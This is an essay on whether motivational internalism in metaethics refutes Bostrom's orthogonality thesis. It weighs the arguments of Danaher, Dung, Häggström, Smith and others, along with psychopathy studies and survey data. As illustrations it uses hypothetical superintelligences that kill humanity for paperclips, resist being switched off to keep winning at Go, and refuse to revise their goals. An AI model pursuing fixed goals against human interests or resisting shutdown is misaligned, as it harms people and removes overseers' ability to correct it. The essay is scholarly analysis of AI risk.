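# The Motivational Internalism Objection to the Orthogonality Thesis

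## What the objection claims

The motivational internalism objection is an argument against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Objectors hold that grasping a moral truth in itself gives an agent some motivation to act on it. A superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, would presumably grasp moral truths at least as well as people do. If so, there are some final goals it could not have. The objection applies an old dispute in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are, to a much newer one about the dangers of advanced AI.

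The usual example is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it becomes superintelligent and comes to know that killing people is wrong, but killing them would free up material for more paperclips. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis think the AI could keep making paperclips, because it would know that killing is wrong much as it knows the boiling point of water, without being moved to stop. Objectors think this knowledge is different because nobody can know that killing is wrong and remain indifferent to it.

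### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." On a graph of intelligence against goals, nearly every point would stand for a possible agent. "More or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi forever.

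Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are worth having. The philosopher John Danaher explained this choice in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, using the example of a person who badly wants to count every blade of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call that person irrational, but an economist would not, provided the person's preferences were consistent. Bostrom's usage is close to the economist's, but also includes great skill at getting what one wants.

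The words "more or less" cover some minor exceptions that Bostrom grants. A system with very low intelligence may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be unintelligent will not remain intelligent for long. The words "in principle" matter much more. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy.

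Readers often miss the differences between versions of the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims: that hostile superintelligence is possible, that there is a substantial chance of it, and that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship. The essay reports two very small polls by its author, which were worded differently. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility.

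Because of this distinction, refuting the thesis as Bostrom worded it requires showing that a large range of goals *cannot* go with high intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may be right, but an unrealistic agent is still possible, so the thesis would stand. Motivational internalism is a promising basis for a refutation because it is itself a claim about what must be true.

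### The metaethical positions

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, "killing people is wrong" can be as true for the paperclip AI as for anybody else, whatever the AI wants. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. One can accept cognitivism and reject realism, as J. L. Mackie did. He thought that moral judgements are beliefs about objective values and that no such values exist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Motivation*, 2006). Non-cognitivists think that a moral judgement is closer to a desire than to a belief.

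Motivational internalism, in its simple form, is the view that, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, 2011). Many internalists now prefer a weaker view, conditional internalism, on which the link holds only for agents who meet some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. Motivational externalists deny that the link is necessary. They think someone can sincerely make a moral judgement and have no motivation to act on it. Their standard example is the amoralist, who seems to understand morality fully but does not care about it.

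The last piece is the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume: beliefs alone cannot motivate action, and some desire is always needed. It makes trouble for the objector. If moral judgements necessarily motivate, and beliefs by themselves never do, then it looks as though moral judgements cannot be beliefs. Non-cognitivists have long argued in just this way. But the objector can hardly follow them, because the whole idea was that a superintelligence would pick up moral motivation by finding things out, and finding things out produces beliefs. If moral judgements are really desires, a machine could learn every fact there is and never come to make one. So the objector will probably want to reject the Humean theory and say that some beliefs move people unaided. (Some philosophers try to keep realism, the Humean theory and a form of internalism together, usually by retreating to the conditional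 kind.)

Immanuel Kant, Hume's traditional rival on this question, held that reason bears on which ends to adopt. On a Kantian view, a sufficiently rational machine might reject the values its makers gave it. A blog post published by Oxford University Press (2015) went further, suggesting that a superintelligence trying to understand the universe might discover a cosmic purpose, and that this knowledge might reliably change the desires of every rational agent.

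Kantians usually also hold that a moral duty to do something always gives one a reason to do it. Björklund and colleagues call this view moral rationalism and warn against confusing it with motivational internalism. Moral rationalism is about what counts in favour of an act, whereas motivational internalism is about the psychology of whoever makes the moral judgement. If moral rationalism is true, the paperclip AI has a reason to spare people whether or not it cares about them, and it is open to criticism for ignoring that reason if it kills them. But this does not settle whether the AI will feel any motivation to stop, and predicting what it will do requires knowing about its psychology.

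### The argument, premise by premise

Danaher had already put the objection into numbered steps two years earlier, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), under the name of the "motivating-belief objection". Renumbered and slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Greater intelligence brings more accurate beliefs, about morality as about everything else.
2. A being with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
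3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to do what accurate moral beliefs require.
4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals, permit others and make others obligatory.
5. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that there are final goals it cannot have.

Danaher finds premise 1 almost true by definition, since an agent with wildly false beliefs would be bad at finding means to its ends. Bostrom is less sure that this extends to moral beliefs. Premise 4 also seems safe to Danaher, unless it turns out that everything is morally permitted. He thinks the "obvious flaw" is in premise 2, which anyone who accepts the Humean theory will reject.

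Premise 2 mentions accurate beliefs, but internalists hold that sincere moral judgements motivate whether or not they are accurate. Someone who sincerely judges that heretics ought to burn has some motivation to act on that judgement. A superintelligence with firm but mistaken moral views would likewise have some motivation to act on them. The objection therefore depends on premise 1 to show that a superintelligence's moral beliefs would be accurate.

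Step 5 is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it is about what becomes more likely as intelligence rises, while the thesis is about what is possible. Danaher's 2014 version fixes this by having the objector claim that certain true beliefs are *necessarily* motivating, so a superintelligence must have some goals and cannot have others. Danaher adds that the objection is strongest when combined with moral realism. If there are moral facts to discover, a sufficiently intelligent being would presumably discover more of them, and they would motivate it.

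How much this combination demands is clearest in the work of Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, counted moral realism among four possible weak points in the standard theory of AI goals. He came back to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), with an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go. The AI could easily work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. Its likely reaction, Häggström thinks, is "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games". Now suppose that the Ten Commandments are the objective moral truth. The AI may still never learn that they are, and if it learns it, it may still not care. So the objector needs three things at once: objective moral truths, the ability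 of any sufficiently intelligent agent to find out what they are, and an internalism strong enough to compel an agent who knows them to obey. Häggström names the package the Moral Realism Tall Order. (He calls the middle condition "moral cognitivism", which is not the usual sense of the term. It is really the claim that moral truths are knowable.)

Moral realism and moral internalism each have respectable support. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, about 41 per cent towards moral internalism, and about 45 per cent towards externalism. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, roughly 27 per cent would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the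 true figure is probably lower. Most specialists therefore seem not to hold the combination the objector defends, although this does not show that it is false.

Even if the objection succeeds in showing that a superintelligence would be moral, the Tall Order would not guarantee anyone's safety. Häggström points to a case from Bostrom's later work in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence might then have strong moral reasons to rebuild all available matter, including human brains, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

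### From some motivation to a different goal

Grant all of Danaher's premises, and his argument still moves too fast in two places.

The argument moves from being *motivated* to act on a moral belief in step 2 to *acting* on it in step 3. Simple internalism implies only that the agent has some motivation. An AI that cares about paperclips a million times more than about sparing people satisfies that definition but will still kill people to make paperclips. On Mackie's reading, Plato held that knowledge of the Good ensures right action, "overruling any contrary inclinations". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject so strong a claim. Today's internalists allow that competing desires can outweigh moral motivation, and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it.

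Danaher would close this gap by saying that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they motivate very strongly, because a moral belief gives one "a decisive reason" to act or refrain. This seems to confuse reasons with motives, as Björklund and colleagues warn against doing, since an agent can have a decisive reason to act and not be moved by it. Häggström avoids the problem by writing compulsion into his third condition, which is clear but makes that condition much harder to defend than anything most internalists believe. *Against Coercion* (2026), a recent statement of the optimistic view, does something similar. It predicts that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is "a genuine moral agent" will align with objective values whatever its designers want. Yet the same paper observes that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them. The prediction therefore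 follows only if genuine moral agency includes a settled will to do right, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence must have agency of that kind. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, leaves the question open, listing moral reasoning and moral intentionality, the intention to do what is right, as separate capacities that an AI would need before anyone could credit it with an ethics of its own.

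The other jump is between steps 3 and 5, where the argument goes from a change in what the agent does to a change in what it ultimately wants. *The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, unintentionally illustrates this. It argues that a paperclip-making superintelligence would have to predict how people will react to its plans, that it could not do so without learning their morals, and that if moral truths motivate by themselves, learning them would compel it to behave morally. The AI would then change its plans to avoid harming anyone, but its final goal would still be to make paperclips.

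An objector can answer that if the AI now avoids killing for its own sake, then avoiding killing has become one of its final goals, so the original example, an AI that wants *only* paperclips, is impossible. This is a fair point, but its force depends on how strong the new motive is. If every superintelligence must have some faint concern for morality alongside whatever else it wants, "more or less any final goal" is still a reasonable description of the goals it could have.

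Getting the AI to give up paperclips altogether is harder. In Häggström's example, the AI wonders whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, and by that standard its present goal is nearly always best. Häggström once argued that if the AI did switch because it had recognised a worthier goal, that would show that paperclips had never been its final goal. He now concedes that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that minds with stable final goals of that kind are possible, which an objector who relies on the full Tall Order denies.

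Assessing the objection therefore depends first on whether sincere moral judgement must motivate at all. If it must, the next question is whether that rules out the paperclip AI, or whether such an agent could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense and yet lack the moral judgements or override them. It is a further question whether anyone could actually build a superintelligence that is not motivated by morality. Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* addresses this more practical question and sets aside the dispute over moral realism, on the grounds that nobody can currently resolve it by experiment.

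## Must moral judgement motivate?

Motivational internalism is one of three claims that are individually plausible and hard to hold together. Michael Smith, a philosopher at Princeton University, built the book *The Moral Problem* (1994) around them:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs about an objective subject matter.
2. Moral judgements have some necessary connection with motivation.
3. Beliefs cannot motivate anyone without the help of a separate desire.

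Suppose Ann believes that she ought to give money to famine relief. On the Humean theory, the belief can motivate her only if she also has a suitable desire. Because the desire is a separate state of mind, she could have had the belief without it, and her moral judgement could then have left her indifferent. Internalism denies that this is possible. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still treats this clash as the central problem of metaethics.

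The objector to the orthogonality thesis needs moral judgements to be both learnable and motivating, so they have to reject the third claim. Many internalists reject the first instead, which doesn't help the objector. Eggers, in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, traces these internalists' argument to Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, though scholars dispute whether Hume was a non-cognitivist.

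As evidence that morality influences action, Hume cited "common experience", which he said shows that people "are often govern'd by their duties". Externalists agree. Internalists need a further argument to show that moral judgement necessarily motivates, and Smith offered the best-known one.

### How motives follow a change of mind

Smith gives the example of a voter who intends to vote for one party until a friend persuades her that it would be right to vote for the other. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will want to vote for the other party, and if the friend later changes her mind back, her motivation will change back too. Any theory of moral judgement has to explain why the motive follows the judgement so reliably.

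Internalists can say that the judgement itself produces the motive, at least in someone who is practically rational. Externalists have to add a desire, and Smith argues that the only one that could explain the motive is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. The voter would then care about fairness, or about the people her vote affects, only because caring about them is right. Smith thinks that good people care about such things directly, and that caring only about rightness as such makes a fetish of morality.

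Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answered for the externalists in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). She accepts that good people want to do what is right as such, and sees nothing objectionable in it. As Wallace (2001) explains in a commentary, externalists need not say that this is a good person's *only* moral motive. Someone might start helping refugees because she thinks it her duty, and come to care about them for their own sake. I think this is the natural description of many conscientious people, so Smith's argument does not refute externalism.

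Smith's argument would be of limited use to the objector even if it succeeded. The pattern he wants to explain, that motivation changes when moral judgement does, occurs in people who are already good and strong-willed. An AI that wants only paperclips is not a good person on any moral theory, so the way good people respond to moral argument gives no reason to expect the same response from it.

### The amoralist

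The usual argument against internalism appeals to the amoralist, someone who recognises what morality demands and asks why anyone should care. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink pointed out that we seem able to imagine such a person. The amoralist's question may have a good answer, but internalism implies that nobody could ask it sincerely, and so rules out a sceptic whom moral philosophers ought to take seriously.

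Svavarsdóttir described such a person in more detail. Virginia tries to persuade Patrick to help victims of political persecution. Patrick agrees that helping would be right, but he does not care at all. He is neither lying nor weak-willed, and he seems as good as anyone at moral reasoning. An internalist can insist either that Patrick has some motivation to help, too faint to show in his behaviour, or that he does not really accept the judgement. Svavarsdóttir finds it more plausible that he accepts it and does not care, but her argument does not depend on that intuition. She says that anyone who rules out a reasonable-looking explanation in advance must justify ruling it out, and that internalists can do this only by assuming internalism. Wallace agrees that this defeats the simple form of internalism.

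R. M. Hare had already given internalists a way to redescribe people like Patrick, as using moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When Patrick says that he ought to help, he means only that other people call helping obligatory. People do sometimes speak this way, as when an atheist tells a visitor which foods are sinful. But Hare's account fits badly with an amoralist who disagrees with everyone else about what is right, since he cannot be reporting their opinions. Svavarsdóttir adds that it is an unnatural reading of Patrick, which we should accept only if we have independent grounds for thinking that nobody can acknowledge a moral requirement and remain indifferent to it.

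Johnson (2001) makes two replies for the internalist. First, investigators judge a hypothesis by how well it explains a whole pattern of evidence. If internalism explains the general pattern of moral judgement and motivation better than externalism, internalists may legitimately look for another explanation of an odd case like Patrick. Second, Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet she keeps telling him about the cruelty and injustice of the persecution. Johnson thinks this is rational only if she believes that moral considerations can motivate on their own.

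The point about method is fair, but it shows at most that internalism is the better-supported hypothesis, and the objector needs it to be a necessary truth. The point about Virginia is weaker. Details of cruelty can arouse pity in someone with no interest in morality as such, so she has a good reason to mention them even if externalism is true. And if she assumes that moral considerations must move everyone in the end, she could be wrong about Patrick.

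### Evidence from psychopaths

Psychopaths are the obvious candidates for real amoralists, and psychologists have tested whether they understand morality. Psychologists usually test whether they can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. Most people, including young children, think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, while talking in class is wrong only because there is a rule against it.

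In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not draw the distinction. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. This seems to support internalism, because the people who lacked moral motivation also lacked part of the ordinary concept of a moral wrong. But Blair had predicted that the psychopaths would treat moral wrongs as mere breaches of convention, and they instead treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs, perhaps because they were trying to look reformed.

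Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a study to deal with this problem, published in 2012 as *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* They had 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so that calling everything seriously wrong would not help. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some components of the score did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

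I give more weight to the later study, which was much larger and left less room for strategic answers. It is still weak evidence for externalism. A prisoner can sort wrongs correctly by knowing how other people sort them, which is what Hare would say he is doing, and psychopathy does not imply having no moral motivation at all. The opposite result would not have established internalism either. If every psychopath had failed the test, that would show that moral understanding and moral motivation go together in human brains, but not that they must do so in every possible mind.

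Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of them were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they had reasons to oppose the regime that required no special moral insight. Those who opposed it on moral grounds presumably already cared about morality.

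### What philosophers think

Specialists have not reached a consensus. Dung cites metaethicists' answers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, and philosophers in general divide in much the same way. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports 62.07 per cent for moral realism, 41.01 per cent for internalism about moral motivation and 39.33 per cent for externalism.

The rough figure of 27 per cent for metaethicists who hold both realism and internalism assumes that the two opinions are unrelated. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from about 6.5 to 41.2 per cent, provided the same metaethicists answered both questions. The lower bound follows because the shares of realists (65.35 per cent) and internalists (41.18 per cent) add up to 106.53 per cent, and the upper bound would be reached if every internalist were a realist. The lower bound is not secure, however, because respondents could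 skip questions. Among philosophers of all kinds, 1,719 of the 1,785 respondents answered the question about realism and only 1,429 answered the one about internalism. About 1,067 were realists and 586 were internalists, totals that are possible even if no respondent held both views.

Even the upper figure overstates support for the objection, because the survey offered a choice between "internalism" and "externalism" without separating strong forms of internalism from weak ones. About 6 per cent of those who responded to the question said it was too unclear to answer. In departments that PhilPapers could compare across its two surveys, internalism led externalism by about 35 per cent to 30 in 2009, but externalism led by about 33 to 30 in 2020. All these figures are shares of opinion, so the fact that 41 per cent of metaethicists favour internalism does not make it 41 per cent likely to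 be true.

### Which internalism?

If some form of internalism is true, its implications for a superintelligence depend on whether it is the conditional form or the simple form, which has no exceptions and which Dung calls strong internalism.

Definitions of internalism very often include conditions. The one that Svavarsdóttir attacks, which Skorupski (2001) quotes, makes an exception for "individuals suffering from motivational disorders". Dung points out that a superintelligence might fail such a condition. If the condition is having a normal human psychology, an AI that wants only paperclips clearly fails it.

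If the condition is practical rationality, the answer is less obvious, because a superintelligence ought to be extremely rational. Much depends on what rationality includes. Wallace thinks it requires people to be motivated in line with their own judgements about what they have reason to do. On this view, Patrick is irrational if he thinks the victims' suffering gives him a strong reason to help but feels no motivation to do so, perhaps because he is depressed. If he instead agrees that helping is morally required but denies that this gives him any reason to help, he is mistaken about his reasons, but not irrational. The paperclip AI could likewise know that killing people is wrong, think this gives it no reason to stop, and be perfectly rational in Wallace's sense.

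Smith asks more of a rational agent. In *The Moral Problem*, he holds that desires are beyond rational criticism only if they are coherent and suitably general, and everyone whose desires met these standards would converge on them. If all such agents would converge on wanting people to live, then wanting only paperclips is open to rational criticism. Smith has since abandoned part of the argument for this view and now starts from what it is to be an agent. He argues that any reflective agent that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it is subject to moral requirements. That would include the paperclip AI. But an agent can be subject to a requirement without complying with it, and Smith allows for perverse agents who act on considerations that they know count against what they are doing. An AI with unreasonable desires in Smith's sense could still be very good at satisfying them,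 which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

### Dung's argument

The objector does better with strong internalism, which has no condition for the AI to fail. Dung grants it for the sake of argument, together with moral realism and the assumption that moral truths are knowable, and argues that an unmoved superintelligence would still be possible. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Strong internalism is a claim about concepts. It tells us when we may describe someone as making a moral judgement, and makes no prediction about what moral judgements will cause.
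2. Internalists therefore do not deny that there could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers, gives wise advice and has no inclination to behave morally.
3. They deny only that such a professor makes genuine moral judgements. Some say with Hare that the professor uses moral words in inverted commas, and others that the professor lacks real competence with them.
4. On all these accounts, what disqualifies the professor's judgements is that they do not motivate. It has nothing to do with a lack of intelligence.
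5. A superintelligence could be in the same position. It could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and strong internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

"This is not comforting," Dung observes. I think the argument is right about what internalism can do on its own. The rule that only unmarried men count as bachelors does not stop a bachelor from marrying; it only determines what we may call him afterwards. Likewise, a rule that nothing counts as a moral judgement unless it motivates does not give a motive to a machine that lacks one.

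Besides internalism, the original argument assumed that a superintelligence would *know* the moral truths. Dung's conclusion conflicts with that assumption, because an agent that makes no genuine moral judgements has no moral beliefs, and therefore no moral knowledge. The objector can reply that a machine with no moral knowledge would not be superintelligent, since ordinary people know that killing is wrong, and a superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds them in virtually all domains of interest, surely including morality.

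This is the objector's best answer, and morality is too large a domain to exclude just by pointing to the word "virtually" in the definition. A better response is that the definition concerns cognitive performance, and Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people ought to do and at writing papers on ethics. If the machine outperforms every human moral philosopher and lacks only the motive to act morally, the objector has to count a missing motive as a cognitive failing. One can choose to use "superintelligence" that way, but the machine would be just as capable of carrying out its plans under another name.

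The objector can still argue that lacking sincere moral judgement would limit the machine's performance. A speaker who uses moral words in inverted commas depends on other people's opinions, and realists think that everyone could be wrong about some moral question. To discover a truth that humanity has missed, the machine might have to make moral judgements of its own. Perhaps it could instead work out what a sincere and better-informed person would conclude, much as a colour-blind chemist with a spectrometer can sort paints more finely than people with normal sight. Some philosophers would reject the comparison. John McDowell, for instance, has argued that a virtuous person sees situations in a way that someone unmoved by them cannot fully share. If he is right, there are some moral truths the machine could not discover.

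*The domain of orthogonality* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an agent might have "impeccable instrumental rationality" but lack some faculty it would need to fully understand moral facts. The objector would have to show that lacking this faculty also makes the agent worse at prediction or planning, and it is hard to see why it would. An AI that makes paperclips among people needs to know what they believe about right and wrong, because those beliefs affect what they do. But moral truths that nobody has noticed do not affect anyone's behaviour, so the AI could predict people just as well without knowing them.

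## Does the thesis survive if internalism is true?

Bostrom notes that the Humean theory of motivation would defeat the internalist objection, but he does not rely on that theory. He lists other ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral beliefs do motivate. An agent might have desires that outweigh its moral motivation, or it might be highly intelligent without forming the relevant moral beliefs. Its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs or desires. Or the agent might be very good at getting what it wants while lacking some other part of rationality that a full understanding of morality requires.

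The thesis is about which agents are possible, so Bostrom needs only one of these replies to work for nearly any goal.

### Outweighing the moral motive

Suppose the paperclip AI believes that killing people is wrong and, as internalism requires, has some desire to spare them, but its desire for paperclips is 1,000 times as strong. It gives a plan 1 point for sparing everyone and up to 1,000 points for paperclips, in proportion to how many the plan would produce. Killing everyone produces the most paperclips possible and scores 1,000. If sparing everyone would reduce the number of paperclips by 1 per cent, that plan scores 990 + 1 = 991, so the AI kills everyone.

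The moral motive still makes a difference in some cases. If sparing people meant losing only one paperclip in 10,000, that plan would score 999.9 + 1 = 1,000.9, and the AI would let them live. The two plans score the same when the loss is one paperclip in a thousand. An AI that could make paperclips from the whole solar system might well lose less than that by sparing people, since the Earth has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass. But people might also try to switch the AI off, which would increase the loss from sparing them.

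But internalism guarantees only a weight above zero, not a weight of 1. If the weight were a millionth, the AI would kill everyone for anything more than a billionth of its paperclips, and the Earth's material would be worth far more to it than that. However few paperclips the AI would lose by sparing people, a small enough positive weight would not stop it from killing them.

Danaher doubts that moral motivation could be so weak. In the 2014 post on Philosophical Disquisitions, he expects a staunch moral realist to say that moral beliefs would overwhelm any other goal the agent had. The moral motive would then need a weight above 1,000 in this example, and more for an AI that cared more about paperclips, or it would have to act as a veto that no number of paperclips could outweigh. Someone could hold such a view, but it is much stronger than internalism, and people often don't do what they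 sincerely think they ought to do.

Another answer is that the AI's desire for paperclips would not survive reflection. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone with a powerful drive to make paperclips and an aversion to everything else. Once this person experienced pleasure, they would realise that it was more worth bringing about than paperclips. People have overcome evolved feelings of disgust by thinking about them, and an AI could do the same with its desire for paperclips.

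But people who overcome disgust usually do so because they care about something else, such as fairness or the happiness of the people who disgust them. The AI in the example also cares about something else, but only with a weight of 1. Reflection would lead it to reverse the weights only if it responded to what is worth wanting and not just to what it wants. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that any really rational agent would respond in this way, but internalism does not imply this claim about rationality. Bentham's Bulldog still gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50 per cent.

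### Intelligence without the moral beliefs

Bostrom next suggests that an AI could be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs. Danaher had thought it almost true by definition that intelligence brings accurate beliefs, but by 2014 he took Bostrom's suggestion more seriously. He compared it to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards whatever helps creatures survive, and that false beliefs might sometimes do this as well as true ones. A machine that is good at achieving its goals might likewise have false beliefs, or none, about matters that don't affect its success. Plantinga's argument is controversial, and Danaher adds that human designers would presumably try to build an AI that finds the truth. But Bostrom claims only that intelligence does not guarantee true beliefs in every domain, which Danaher calls "a harder claim to defeat".

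Bentham's Bulldog replies that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, as well as necessary truths such as that no bachelor is married. If it can discover these abstract truths, the reply goes, it can discover moral ones too. But moral errors wouldn't make the AI's plans fail in the way that errors in calculus would make its rockets miss. People may protest, but the AI can predict their protests without agreeing with them. The essay also compares the paperclip AI to a brilliant creationist, whom we can imagine even though we should expect a good general reasoner to accept evolution. That may be a reason to think the paperclip AI is unlikely, but it doesn't make it impossible.

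The AI's moral beliefs might also be false. If it sincerely concluded that it ought to make as many paperclips as possible, then under internalism that belief would only reinforce its original goal. This could happen even if moral realism is true, because very clever agents could still fail to find the moral truth.

Bostrom's suggestion about alien minds adds little. He says that a highly intelligent "optimization process" might have no clear equivalent of beliefs and desires, and that this would support the thesis if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. Danaher rightly objects that this more or less restates the orthogonality thesis. It is also hard to see what such a mind would be like, since to plan at all it would have to keep track of how things are and steer towards some outcomes and away from others, and whatever did this would be much like beliefs and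 desires. A defender could instead say that the system lacks only *moral* beliefs, but that repeats the previous suggestion.

### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Bostrom's remaining reply relies on his narrow definition of intelligence, and he explains the reply with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. He would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit called this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference and considered it irrational.

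Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays, is irrational. He says the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and therefore very intelligent in the sense that matters for the thesis. He says the same of an AI that lacks a faculty needed to fully comprehend moral facts.

Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He suspects that if Parfit's example works at all, it is because people who were really good at planning could not remain indifferent to what happens to them on Tuesdays.

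This point has some force, because someone who keeps undoing his own plans is not planning well. On Monday the man books a painful operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he does whatever he can to cancel it. The philosopher Sharon Street has compared his earlier and later selves to enemies at war, according to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that responds to her. But the conflict comes from the change in his preferences at midnight, and it disappears if he is also indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesday. Street thinks a man like that is not obviously irrational, because someone who does not mind his pain may hardly be suffering.

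The blog post replies with a case in which he would certainly suffer. A machine will give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, perhaps while making him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he is truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering, and the post concludes that he is as irrational as ever.

Even if that is correct, he has not made a mistake in planning. He knows what each option will feel like and gets the one he prefers. Parfit also specifies that the man has no false beliefs about pain, time or his own identity, so more information would not help. The example is therefore awkward for Bentham's Bulldog, who uses it to argue that a superintelligence would give up paperclips just as a fully rational man would give up his indifference to Tuesdays. If a man can know all the relevant facts and plan perfectly and still have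 an irrational preference, a machine presumably can too. The paperclip AI plans even better than Parfit's man, since it wants the same thing every day.

Danaher is right that a definition cannot settle what is possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly criticizes classical decision theory for assuming from the start that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. But Bostrom has a good reason for defining intelligence as he does. He wants to predict what different systems would do, and a system with foolish or wicked goals could still be very powerful.

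### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

The narrow definition of intelligence may weaken the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. That argument has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which is human intelligence but more of it, and which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of serving a given goal. They therefore conclude that the argument is invalid.

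Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI suppose that the program could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet these people seem to suppose it would never think "some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

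Häggström answers that the program could consider any thought a human can, but would not necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. For a program that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so it would be false that killing all humans has negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. But Müller and Cannon are talking about moral value, and a program that understands people can understand what they mean by it. Häggström also concedes that the words might have an objective meaning, in which case the answer depends on his Moral Realism Tall Order.

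Häggström's better argument is about ecosystems. The paperclip AI judges any change of goal by the number of paperclips that would result, so it nearly always keeps the goal it has. Häggström imagines an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip AI agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip AI agrees at once because that will result in more paperclips.

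Müller and Cannon could point out that people revise their goals. Dung suggests that the human equivalent of the AI's final goal might be a basic drive, such as the drive to eat or breathe, which people do not revise. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause. But even though people can give up a goal after reflecting on it, it does not follow that every intelligent agent must.

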